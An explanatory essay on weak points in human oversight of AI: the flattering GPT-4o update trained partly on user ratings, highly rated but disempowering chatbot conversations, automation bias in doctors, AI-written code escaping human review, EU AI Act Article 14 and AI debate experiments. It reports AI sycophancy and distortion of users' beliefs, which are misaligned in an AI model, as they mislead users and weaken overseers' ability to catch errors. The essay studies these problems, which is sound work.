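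The GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering shows what can go wrong when a company relies on users' ratings. OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used ChatGPT. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

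The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own data that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. Willison's blog post from that Wednesday (2025) mentions several journalists who had already been looking into the story. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

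Users liked the new version in the test but complained about it within days of release. One reason could be that a thumbs-up usually judges a single reply, and a compliment that is pleasant once becomes suspicious when everyone gets it. Someone rating replies alone could not see that others were getting the same compliments, which became apparent when people shared screenshots.

We also can't learn much about the typical user from the public reaction. If only one user in 10,000 recognised the problem and complained, a service with 100 million users would still receive 10,000 complaints. The other 99.99% might not have noticed the problem, or might have noticed and not minded. The comparison test is better evidence about ordinary users because it didn't depend on anyone choosing to complain, but OpenAI hasn't published the test's figures.

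The expert testers' unease is easy to overrate too. We know about it because the release went badly, and we don't know how often testers have felt the same about releases that went well. Still, they had used earlier models extensively and knew how OpenAI wanted the new one to behave, so they had something to compare it with. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns like theirs block a launch even when the metrics look good.

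Public complaints are less likely to expose milder sycophancy. Allan Brooks began his 21-day conversation with ChatGPT about mathematics after OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update, and ChatGPT still often praised him without justification.

### Harmful conversations that users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looked for conversations that could disempower users, for example by leaving them with a distorted view of reality. Severe risk of such distortion was rare, appearing in roughly one in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Software development made up about 40% of use but carried little risk.

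Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A company that trained on those ratings without correcting for this would reward the behaviour it wanted to prevent. Similarly, Naveed and Fain's participants liked the most accurate persona least.

But the study mainly measured the potential for harm, and it found fewer conversations in which harm seemed to have occurred. Some high ratings may have come from people who received comfort when they needed it and were no worse off. A rating also reflects only what the user knows at the time. Someone who likes a message Claude wrote for them to send to their partner may feel differently after the partner replies.

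### People who approve AI output at work

Reviewers at work usually see one recommendation at a time, and because most recommendations are sound, they are tempted to stop looking closely. Researchers studied this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes the bias to how people divide their attention. Language models may make it worse by adding fluent explanations to their advice.

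Some of the best evidence comes from doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials:

- In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.
- In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer.
- In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or a second opinion, but the doctors and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

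The extra time in the 2025 trial suggests that those doctors were not just approving whatever GPT-4 wrote. But in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect. The title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) indicates that benefit and harm can occur together.

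Adding a careful reviewer might not improve on the AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. A doctor corrects 40% of its mistakes, which helps four patients, but also wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers, which harms four or five. The overall result is no better than the AI's alone.

The doctor's task gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI were right in 98 cases, the doctor would correct fewer than one mistake on average, and would have to overrule less than 1% of its correct answers to avoid introducing more mistakes than they corrected.

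### More code than people can review

In programming, AI can increase the amount of work faster than the number of people reviewing it. Developers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that had set out to double its output. AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the level of early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

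The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so the number without human review grew about ninefold, from about 11 for every 100 the company used to handle to about 99 of the 310 or so it handles now.

People still reviewed some work carefully. After the company set its target, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, after accounting for the AI-written changes being about 56% larger. The company kept up mostly by letting more work skip human review.

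Despite this, the revert rate (the share of changes the company later undid) stayed flat. This is some evidence against a collapse in quality, because developers would probably have undone more changes if many more had been broken. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that people used to catch, or people may have skipped mainly the safest changes.

But a flat revert rate on three times as many changes still means about three times as many reverts. Developers also tend to revert a change only when it causes an obvious problem soon afterwards. They may fix a smaller fault with another change, which doesn't count as a revert, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The revert rate also doesn't show whether anyone at the company still understands the code.

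Public software projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for most of it.

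When people do review AI-written code, they seem to review it more carefully. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by people. The extra rounds take time that reviewers could have spent on changes nobody has read.

### What European law asks of reviewers

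The European Union legally requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the July 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, reject or override its output, and stop the system.

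These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the 2026 delay moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will usually not cover an ordinary chatbot giving advice about a quarrel.

Knowing about automation bias may not protect people from it. Warnings to chatbot users have had mixed results, and an overseer who knows about the bias still needs time and independent information to find a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The company that provides an AI system must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but much of the bias depends on workloads and deadlines at the organisation that uses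 the system.

The law is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Two reviewers should catch more mistakes than one, unless both defer to the system.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check whether oversight works, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff have been trained, but only a test with known answers can show whether reviewers reject wrong outputs more often than right ones.

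### Judges who hear both sides

Reviewers might do better if they saw more than an answer and the AI's own reasons for it. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Debate also suits the problem of sycophancy, because one model always argues against whatever the judge already believes.

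*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time.

After a debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2%. After hearing a single adviser, they were right 60.0% of the time, down from 61.4%. The advantage of debate was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points among sceptics.

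The single-adviser results also help show how people treat agreement. This table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how often judges' final answers matched the adviser's.

| Adviser's position | Ended with a right adviser's answer | Ended with a wrong adviser's answer | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the judge's first answer | 89.6% | 81.1% | 8.5 points |
| Disagreed with the judge's first answer | 74.7% | 50.7% | 24.0 points |

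Judges were better at telling good advice from bad when the adviser disagreed with them, which fits people's tendency to examine opposing views more closely. By a rough calculation, the difference between 8.5 and 24.0 points is at the edge of statistical significance, even before accounting for each person judging several claims. Advisers who were wrong still talked people out of a correct answer about half of the time.

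Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate. After a single adviser they scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

A larger experiment with newer models points the same way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser changed it little (51.3% before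 and 48.8% after).

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with a single adviser is less certain. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, so the nine-point gap in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. Even after debate, judges were right only 57.6% of the time.

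Combining judges' answers improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped the answers and gave more weight to more confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was a fairly useful guide after a debate, since judges who were at least 75% sure were right 74% of the time.

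Debates don't always help. Carro and colleagues review earlier studies in which debate worked when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly. Debates also take time, about 11 minutes per session in Rahman and colleagues' study, which may be reasonable for a medical decision but not for every change to a company's code.

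AI judges would be faster than human ones, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results with them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both models were more accurate than the human judges, even before reading a debate.
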